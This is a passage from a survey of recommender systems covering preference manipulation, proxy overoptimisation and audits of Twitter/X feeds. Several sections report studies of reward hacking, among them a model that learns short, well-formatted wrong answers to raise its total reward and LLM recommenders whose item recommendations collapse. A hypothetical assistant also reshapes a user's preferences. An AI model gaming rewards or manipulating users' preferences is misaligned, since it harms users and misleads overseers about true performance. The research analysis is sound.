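r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜ^random)

Here r(u) is how much the chosen item is worth to someone with preferences u. The three sets of preferences are the user's current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have by now if they had been shown random items. An item that someone enjoys only because the recommender has changed their preferences scores well on the first term and badly on the other two. All three terms had equal weight in the experiments.

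| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step engagement | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Next-step, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Maximising long-term engagement without a penalty gathered users in one region of the circle, where they picked items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalty worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender entirely on the network's simulated users, with a true total of 15.5. The network overestimated the unpenalised version's total as 7.2 instead of 3.4, but its estimates still put the two versions in the right order.

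The penalised recommender unsurprisingly gets the highest total, since it was trained to maximise it. The more useful finding is that ordinary interaction records were enough to train it. But the researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they acknowledge that real preferences also depend on people's beliefs about the world. The baseline, a feed of random uploads, is also debatable because it would influence people in its own way. Penalising departures from it would count against a recommender that helped somebody discover a lifelong interest.

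### Evidence from real users

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which American users of X were paid to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Of these, 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change.

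Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. This may be partly because the algorithm leads users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Among participants whose feeds the researchers recorded, those who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who hadn't. A platform therefore can't recover people's original preferences by pausing its recommender, and needs a comparison group from the beginning.

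Gauthier and colleagues measured political opinions on one platform at one time, not preferences between posts, and relied mostly on participants' reports that they had used the assigned feed. The people who originally chose each feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

Other evidence suggests that recommendations don't change political attitudes quickly. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and varied how partisan its recommendations were. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is much stronger evidence against large, immediate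 effects than against slow ones.

A more direct test would randomly assign new users to one of two recommenders and later ask both groups to compare the same pairs of videos. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in their answers would be evidence that at least one recommender had changed its users' preferences.

### Whose preferences should count?

Suppose a platform could measure every shift perfectly. It would still have to decide which preferences to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues write the value of a series of events as

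Σₜ R_θ(what happens at time t)

where R_θ gives the value of an event to someone in state of mind θ. They compare eight objectives, which mostly differ in whose θ they use.

Judging each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment rewards the recommender for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This rule seems natural because the user is the one living through that moment.

Using the preferences people had at the start removes the reward for winning Bob over, but it can cause lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective keeps him one, and pulls him back if he begins to change his mind. It can also keep people from learning. Charlie, another of the paper's characters, uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences while he approved of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot encourages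 those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Collecting new answers may not help, because someone who is locked in will ask for more of the same.

Serving someone's initial preferences can even make them miserable by their own later standards. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even after he comes to hate it.

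People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to use their final preferences. But a system can then succeed by changing those preferences. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant that maximises her final satisfaction might calm her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt. Alice would be happy with this outcome in the end, but it would have horrified her at the start.

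Another possibility is to use the preferences people would have developed without the system. These preferences can change, but only in ways they would have changed anyway. If Charlie would never have questioned his thinking on his own, the rule gives a chatbot no reason to help him do so.

Some philosophers would appeal to what people would want if they were fully informed and thought clearly. Nobody can observe those preferences, so designers have to guess them. A designer who is sure that a wiser Alice would give up fast food could overrule her for ever, and nothing she said would count as evidence against the guess.

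Carroll, Foote and colleagues also propose a rule that lets the system act only if the user, in every state of mind they could reach, would consider the result at least as good as the system doing nothing. This protects the user in all of those states, but in Bob's case it permits only doing nothing. For a recommender, it is unclear what doing nothing would mean, since a feed has to show something. The researchers conclude that all eight objectives either allow harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

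### Acquired tastes and preferences about preferences

The example could have the same numbers with opera in place of Bob's conspiracy videos. He would dislike the first performance, then come to love opera and enjoy every later one. Many people would be grateful for such an introduction. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so we can't use it to decide which kind of influence is acceptable.

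People often need to try things before they know whether they value them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) models a consumer who learns this way while a provider decides what to offer. What the consumer can learn depends on which features appear together. If every opera on a service is four hours long, for example, a bored viewer can't tell whether they dislike opera or long performances. More variety may help. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) followed people as they listened to an unfamiliar genre, and proposes that more diverse recommendations could make such listeners more willing to explore.

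One way to distinguish opera from conspiracy theories is to ask which preferences people want to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt popularised this idea in 1971 with the example of an addict who craves a drug but wishes to be free of the craving. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest letting R_θ also assign a value to changing from one state of mind to another. Suppose an opera novice expects to dislike the first three performances, at −100 each, but values coming to love opera at +500. Under their initial preferences, the whole experience is then worth +200. Under Bob's initial preferences, becoming a conspiracy theorist would be a further loss. The rule that requires agreement could now allow the opera and still forbid the conspiracy videos.

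Users may already act on such preferences. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations so that their opinions can return to where they were. These users can adjust how much recommended content they consume as their opinions drift. Under some conditions, they prefer this to following a fixed policy, although it means they consume less.

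But a recommender can change preferences about preferences too. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he may be glad he became one, so his approval afterwards proves little. Asking beforehand is also unreliable, because people can't easily judge a taste they have never had. A platform could ask at both times and treat a shift as welcome only if the person approves both times. It would miss some changes that people would welcome only afterwards, but it would catch Bob's case. It would have to give the earlier answer full weight instead of discounting it as out of date.

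### Raising the average by making users alike

Aggregation rules take people's preferences as given and select the best compromise between them. A recommender that influences preferences can also raise its average by making them more alike, so that less compromise is needed. In the keen-majority version of the three-video example, showing everyone A gives an average of only 0.51, because 49 users get nothing from it, and perfect personalisation reaches only 0.56. If repeated exposure led five of the 49 to value A as the majority does, showing everyone A would match perfect personalisation, and if it led all 49 to do so, the average would rise to 1.

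The comparisons would then seem to show that the platform had been right. A's 51 to 49 win would become unanimous, and a single score would describe users' preferences much better than before.

Dean and Morgenstern's model shows the same effect without any deliberate attempt to convert people. If three users have tastes 10, 40 and 70 degrees from an item, and each is shown it ten times with η at 0.2, their average affinity for it rises from 0.70 to 0.97, and the gap between the two most different users shrinks from 60 degrees to 22. Personalisation doesn't necessarily prevent this. If each user gets the closest available item, tastes gather around the items in the catalogue, and small differences between neighbouring users disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse.

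People can become more alike within groups while the groups move apart. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies an algorithm designed for fixed tastes, even though its recommendations change them. The more it shows items it predicts people will like instead of trying others, the more it can polarise users. The paper also describes a 2021 model by Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues in which engagement rises as preferences become less diverse.

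Better recommendations don't have to push everyone towards the same things. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, in which improvements to the recommender moved viewing towards moderately popular titles that suited people better. This shows a change in what people watched, but doesn't show whether their preferences changed.

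To check whether an improvement comes from changing users, a platform could also calculate the average using their original preferences. In the three-video example, converting all 49 raises the average from 0.51 to 1 by their new preferences, but leaves it at 0.51 by their old ones. A gap like this identifies cases where somebody needs to ask the users whether they welcome the change. It doesn't settle which preferences should count, since a group that had learned to love opera would produce the same pattern.

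## How does optimising a learned score depart from what users value?

A recommender can serve its users badly even if their tastes never change, because it optimises a proxy, which is a measured or learned quantity, such as predicted clicks or a fitted score, used in place of what users value. The score may be a poor compromise between users because of the voting rule behind it. Even a score that aims at the right compromise contains errors, and choosing the items with the highest scores tends to favour those it overestimates.

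### The top scorer among 1,000 videos

Suppose a platform scores 1,000 videos. Each score is the video's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be 4.6, but the video that gets it will have a true value of only 2.3.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because they add two equally spread quantities. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, and 3.24 × 1.41 is about 4.6. Since value and error are equally spread, each accounts for half of a high score on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

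expected value = average value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Errors of this kind make the top-scoring video worth less than its score, but choosing by score is still far better than choosing at random. The best of the 1,000 videos is worth 3.2 on average. The top-scoring video is worth 0.9 less than that, while a random video is worth 0 on average. With a million videos, the highest score would be 6.9 and the video with that score would be worth 3.4. A higher score always means a higher expected value, so these errors can't explain overoptimisation, in which optimising a proxy too far makes the true objective stop improving or get worse.

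Rare but very large errors in the score can make the result worse when the system searches a larger catalogue. Suppose that bots inflate the numbers of one video in 1,000, regardless of its quality, and this adds 10 points to its score. The top scorer among 100 videos is then worth about 1.6 on average, while the top scorer among 1,000 is worth only about 1.0. A catalogue of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one inflated video, which will almost certainly rank first.

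Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. When errors are normally distributed, a video with a very high score is most likely a good video with an error in its favour. When errors are heavy-tailed, it is most likely an ordinary video with one very large error, so the expected value of the top-scoring video can fall back towards the average as its score rises.

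### How stronger optimisation magnifies small errors

When developers train with a KL penalty, they look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, i) under π − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, i) is the score of item i in context x, π_ref is the old policy and τ is the strength of the penalty. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, the solution is

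π*(i | x) = π_ref(i | x) exp(r(x, i)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the score of one item is too high by e, its odds against any correctly scored item are too high by a factor of exp(e/τ). Halving the penalty squares that factor.

Suppose an old policy shows three videos equally often. A dull video is worth 0 and a cookery video is worth 1, and the model scores both correctly. A prank video is worth 0.5, but the model scores it 1.2.

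| Penalty τ | Share of recommendations for the prank | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 33% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 1.20 | 0.50 |

At first the policy improves by dropping the dull video, which the model correctly scores far below the others. Later it can raise the score only by replacing the cookery video with the prank. By the last row, the policy has lost all its gains in true value, but the average score has risen at every step, so watching the score alone would not reveal the problem.

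When errors in the learned score are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its score without becoming more valuable to users, even if it stays close to the old policy. Suppose the old policy shows a worthless video once in a million recommendations, and a mistake gives that video a score of 1,000. Raising its share to 1% adds 10 to the average score at a KL divergence of only 0.08, while 99% of recommendations stay as they were. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that with heavy-tailed error, a policy can do arbitrarily well on the KL-penalised objective while being worth about as much to users as the old policy. When the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is worth more to users than the old one.

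### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues carried out the classic measurement. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels and optimised a chatbot against each proxy. They could then score every resulting chatbot with the gold model.

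They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, the gold scores followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, while the other peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

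Larger proxies and more data allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Independent normal errors alone can't explain the fall. Reinforcement learning also moved the chatbot much further than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so KL divergence, which measures that movement, isn't a good way to compare how hard different methods optimise.

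*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results well. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4, a language model, preferred the new answers.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the spread of true values, the gain over the old policy is at most

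σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, and may only exploit errors. With p at 1, a thousand comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million can support 5.4σ. A thousandfold increase in data therefore raises the ceiling by less than 40%.

The proof treats answers as independent normal draws, so comparing two of them gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, but the formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. As in the earlier study, one large model supplied all the labels, so these experiments measure overoptimisation as if all users had the same preferences. Disagreement between users would add aggregation errors.

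### Users with two selves

Even a perfect prediction of engagement can be a bad proxy for what users value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, in which case the user continues automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self continues to get something out of the session with probability q. Once that stops, it wants to leave, but it can't until an item fails to hook the impulsive self.

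Let v be the average value of an item while the reflective self is interested, and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Then

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each formula is the part of the session that the user would rather have skipped. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With v at 1.5, W at 1 and q at 0.9, the formulas give these results:

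| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform made its items steadily more moreish, engagement would grow by half and then fall to zero. The design that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. The platform could also have reached 14 items per session by keeping p at zero and raising q to 0.93, which would have given the user a benefit of 7, so session length alone can't distinguish the two designs.

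If making items more moreish also makes them more enjoyable, benefit and engagement can rise together at first, before benefit starts to fall while engagement keeps rising. For example, if v is 1.5 + 0.4p, benefit peaks at 6 with 11 items per session, whereas engagement peaks at 18.6 items, where benefit is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are what count, that the reflective self can predict how a session will go, and that every item comes from the same distribution. Users of a real platform would differ in how easily items draw them in, so they would quit at different points and total engagement would fall more gradually than in the model. The model's platform fails even though it is trying to make users happy, because it takes what they do as evidence of what they want.

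### Popular items and niche ones

A different problem arises when users choose what they value most, because a click counts once whether the user found the item mildly pleasant or loved it. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a platform that shows two items per visit. Everyone gets the same base value from popular items. A small fraction p of users values niche items at (1 − p)/p, while the rest value them at −1. If p is 1%, that small group values a niche item at 99, and the average value across all users is zero. Random variation in each item's appeal affects what people choose, and they can choose neither item.

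If fans of niche items are rare enough, showing two popular items every time maximises engagement. With a popular item worth 1, users then pick something on 84.5% of visits. Replacing one popular item with a niche one lowers that to about 75.5% for everyone who isn't a fan. The platform would have to accept this loss to find the fans, and each fan can add at most one choice per visit.

Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one popular item and one niche item, then updating the estimated chance that the user is a fan of niche items. If that chance falls below p, the platform switches to two popular items. Users who aren't fans pick the niche item on about 9% of visits, so the platform switches most of them after one visit. For a platform that plans about 100 visits ahead, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' total value by 53%. A platform that optimised only for the current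 visit would lose 10.6% of its engagement.

The 53% figure depends on the extreme assumption that as fans become rarer in the model, they also become keener, so their combined enjoyment never shrinks. It also depends on comparing strength of feeling between people, which neither clicks nor pairwise comparisons can justify. The researchers got similar results in simulations that used other distributions of niche value and hid both the distribution and the value of popular items from the platform, although engagement and value didn't always conflict. The more robust finding is that a platform with several slots can explore with little harm to users, because a user who dislikes the niche item can pick the other one.

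### How creators respond

The catalogue itself depends on what a platform rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for recommendations by investing in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. In their main example, a video with quality a and tricks b has

- engagement of a + b,
- a benefit to the user of a − b/t + α,
- a cost to its creator of a + γb.

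Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of a video made with no effort. The effort that tricks require, γ, is below 1, which is less than quality requires. The platform recommends the most engaging video that the user would be willing to watch.

Suppose t and α are both 1 and tricks are free. A video with a quality of 0.5 and no tricks has an engagement of 0.5 and gives the user a benefit of 1.5. A rival video with the same quality and tricks of 1.5 has an engagement of 2, so the platform recommends it, but the user's benefit is 0. When every creator reasons this way, users end up with a benefit of 0. Under random recommendations, creators would have no reason to add quality or tricks, and users would get a benefit of 1 from each video.

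Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random recommendation whenever all users have the same tolerance and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, both give users nothing. With two kinds of user, engagement ranking can be better or worse than random recommendation.

When users are all alike, making tricks take more effort lowers the average quality of what they watch, because creators have less effort left for quality. The researchers therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort guessing how to game them. But higher quality doesn't necessarily make users better off. When tricks take no effort, quality is as high as it would be if the platform ranked by quality directly, yet creators add enough tricks to cancel the benefit to users.

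The model also assumes that users can tell before watching whether a video is worth their time. Clickbait works because they often can't, so real users might do worse than zero. As evidence, the researchers report that angrier tweets got slightly more favourites in data collected by Milli and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. They treat favourites as a sign of quality, but favourites are a form of engagement, so this is weak support.

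### Language models trained on a recommender's scores

In experiments on newer recommenders, optimising a learned score narrowed the range of items recommended. These recommenders use a language model that reads a user's history and generates the identifier of the item to recommend. Developers first train the model to predict each user's next item. They can then train it further by reinforcement learning, where the reward is a collaborative-filtering model's score for how well an item suits the user.

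Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, tested this on Amazon data about beauty and sports products. They measured accuracy as the share of users whose actual next item was in the top ten, and variety as the number of different items that came first for at least one user. These are the results when content-based codes identified the items:

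| Training | Beauty: different first items | Beauty: accuracy | Sports: different first items | Sports: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Collaborative-filtering score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Item averages only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Score minus item average | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| Score minus average, rescaled | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

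Li and colleagues call the loss of variety exposure collapse. Overall accuracy on the beauty data barely changed, but accuracy fell for people with less common tastes. Among users whose next item was moderately popular, it fell from 3.5% to 3.2% for beauty products and from 1.2% to 0.5% for sports products.

The collaborative-filtering model wasn't giving everyone the same recommendations. When it ranked the catalogue directly, 3,407 different beauty products came first for somebody. Reinforcement learning alone wasn't to blame either, since training with random rewards left variety almost unchanged. To find the cause, the researchers split each score into two parts:

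r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

The item average m(i) is item i's mean score over a sample of 4,000 user histories, and the personal part ε(u, i) is how far user u's score differs from that mean. Training on m(i) alone produced the most extreme collapse, and training on ε(u, i) alone reversed it. The item average therefore contributes to the collapse, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the original loss it causes. A plausible explanation is that item averages push the model in the same direction for every user, while the personal parts partly cancel out.

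The correction, called centring, subtracts m(i) from every score before training. A further step divides the result by the standard deviation of that item's scores, using a minimum value for the deviation so that tiny ones don't produce very large rewards. Both corrections increased variety in all 16 tested combinations of dataset, item code and scoring model.

Centring can make recommendations less accurate, because an item's average may be high for a good reason. Suppose Ana's scores are 5 for a popular shampoo and 3 for a niche one, while Ben's are 4 and 1. The averages are 4.5 and 2, and subtracting them turns Ana's scores into 0.5 and 1. The niche shampoo now comes first for her, although the model had predicted that she would prefer the popular one. Centring lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points on the beauty data in the table. Greater variety doesn't prove that users are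 better off, and neither study in this area surveyed users about their satisfaction.

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested rewarding a model with either collaborative-filtering scores or a measure of how similar in meaning its suggestion was to the user's next item. In both cases, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. On Amazon's industrial products, final accuracy was 8.9% with collaborative-filtering scores and 5.9% with similarity, compared with 17.1% for a reward of 1 for the correct next item and 0 for anything else. That last reward is harder to game because it comes from a recorded event, but what a person did may not be what they would have wanted on reflection.

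### When valid rewards combine badly

A system can also exploit the way developers add rewards together, even if each reward measures something useful. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for correct answers, proper formatting and keeping to a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the correctness reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09, because the model had learned to give short, properly formatted wrong answers.

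A short, wrong answer in the right format earns 2 points out of 3, while a correct answer in that format earns all 3. The total score is therefore highest for the right answers, but the model got stuck before reaching that maximum. Formatting was easier to learn than mathematics, and once most of the samples were short wrong answers, there were few correct ones left to reinforce.

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues update the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if it is lagging behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. In one model, average accuracy on three sets of problems had fallen from 56% to 38% under fixed weights, but reached 61% with adaptive ones. Correct formatting was less common, at 70% compared with 94% under fixed weights, and the plain average of the three measures was also lower. The adaptive method did better only because correct answers matter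 more than well-formatted ones, a priority the equal weights did not reflect.

The researchers didn't test recommenders, but many recommenders also optimise weighted sums. If developers trained one on a sum of likes, viewing time and survey ratings, likes might improve first and crowd out the rest. Adaptive weights could prevent this, but they would also keep changing how many likes a good survey rating was worth, without anyone deciding to change it.

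### Comparing the remedies

A KL penalty limits all departures from the old policy, whether they improve it or exploit errors in the learned score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It raised the proxy score that a chatbot reached at a given distance from the original, but not its gold score, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. When Li and colleagues made the penalty ten times as strong, the number of distinct items recommended first rose by only 10 for beauty products and 23 for sports. Staying close to the old policy also helps little if that policy was built to maximise clicks.

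Developers can reduce the errors themselves by training an ensemble of reward models and using their average score, or a more cautious figure such as the lowest. If four models had independent errors in the example with 1,000 videos, averaging them would raise the winner's true value from 2.3 to 2.9. If the four shared half of their error variance, the value would rise only to 2.5, and adding more models could not raise it above about 2.65. Models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors. Taking the lowest score may also penalise niche videos, since models' scores tend to differ most for items with little data. In the calibrated ensemble that Halpern and colleagues proposed, by contrast, the models are meant to differ because people disagree.

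Centring takes little effort and needs no new data, but it only helps if developers have correctly identified which part of the score causes trouble. It would not correct the score of a prank video that the model overrates for only some users, and it would discard the information that everybody prefers B to its low-quality copy C.

Of these remedies, only fresh judgements add new information about what users value. They are most useful for the items at the top of the ranking, where errors in the score matter most. In the example with 1,000 videos, suppose the platform takes the ten highest scorers, 1% of the catalogue, and asks enough people about them to learn the videos' true values. The best of the ten will be worth about 3.0 on average, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer and 3.2 for the best video in the catalogue. Aouad and colleagues' pessimistic formula for extra data doesn't apply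 here, because it assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the items' values.

The platform must collect new answers in a way that doesn't repeat the old mistakes. If a misleading thumbnail fooled the people who gave the original answers, asking more people to compare thumbnails will confirm the error, but people who have watched both videos could correct it. The platform also has to keep collecting answers, because training on the new ones will produce a different top ten with different errors.

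## What happens when real feeds are ranked by what people say they want?

Asking people for new judgements improves a recommender only if their answers reflect what they value better than their clicks do. Researchers have started to test this on real social media feeds by asking users about the posts an algorithm chose for them and ranking posts by the answers.

### The Twitter audit

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of ten tweets for each. One set came from the top of the user's algorithmic timeline, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement. The other contained the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow, at least in the short run.

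Users then judged all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their view of each side. The table gives the average difference between the algorithmic and chronological timelines, in standard deviations of the chronological timeline.

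| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | 0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | 0.23 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | 0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
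| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. Readers who dislike a tweet may judge it angrier than it is, but the results were similar when a language model labelled the tweets.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic timeline, but users said they wanted its tweets only slightly more than the most recent ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. The small overall gain must have come from non-political tweets or from a different proportion of political tweets. A chronological timeline is also a weak baseline, because it uses no information about the quality of individual tweets.

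### Ranking the same tweets by users' answers

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithmic one, and more happiness.

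Ranking by stated preferences made feeds less partisan, but almost entirely by showing users fewer tweets from the other side. Users saw fewer tweets hostile to their own side and about as many hostile to the other side. This kind of ranking could therefore show people more politics they already agree with. Amanda Agan and colleagues had earlier found the opposite on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group. People's preference for their own political side may be more deliberate than their preference for their own race or religion.

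There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and engagement predictions had selected half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if more had been available. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of political tweets that users agreed with, so a platform may be able to avoid the problem while still giving users most of what they say they want.

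The third timeline had the advantage of using each person's answers about the tweets it ranked. A platform would have to predict most of those answers, with some error. The audit also captured only a single moment, so it can't show how users or authors would have responded to such a timeline over several months.

### Replies that don't reflect users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated why users' behaviour differs from their stated values. They studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring and achievement. Users reported how important each value was to them, and a language model scored how strongly posts expressed it.

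The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm promoted from those posts. So people had chosen accounts whose posts matched their values fairly well, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts that matched less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

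Different actions reflected users' values to different degrees:

| Action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People seem to reply partly to argue. The weights that Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply far more heavily than a predicted like, so the least representative action had one of the largest weights. An algorithm trained on such replies would show users more posts to argue with, which would draw more replies. Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Their evidence is thin because they recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with scored values, from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement was replies.

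### Letting users set the weights

If a shared set of weights serves some users badly, a platform could let each user choose their own. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same 19 values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum.

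Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser that scores 5 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 5 − 1 = 4. A post about a promotion that scores 1 for caring and 6 for achievement gets 1 − 3 = −2. Like X's formula, this is a weighted sum, but it uses scores for values instead of predicted actions, and the weights are the user's own.

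In the first experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds built from their own X posts. One feed kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by a value the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. When asked which feed contained more of that value, they were right 76.1% of the time. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to recognise the resulting feed. They were right 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% of the time if they had moved several.

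Guessing would give the right answer 50% of the time. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the feed, they recognised it in 52% of trials in the first experiment, and in 45% and 23% of trials in the second. A mixture of several values is evidently hard to see in twenty posts, although the share of correct answers didn't fall much further as people moved more sliders.

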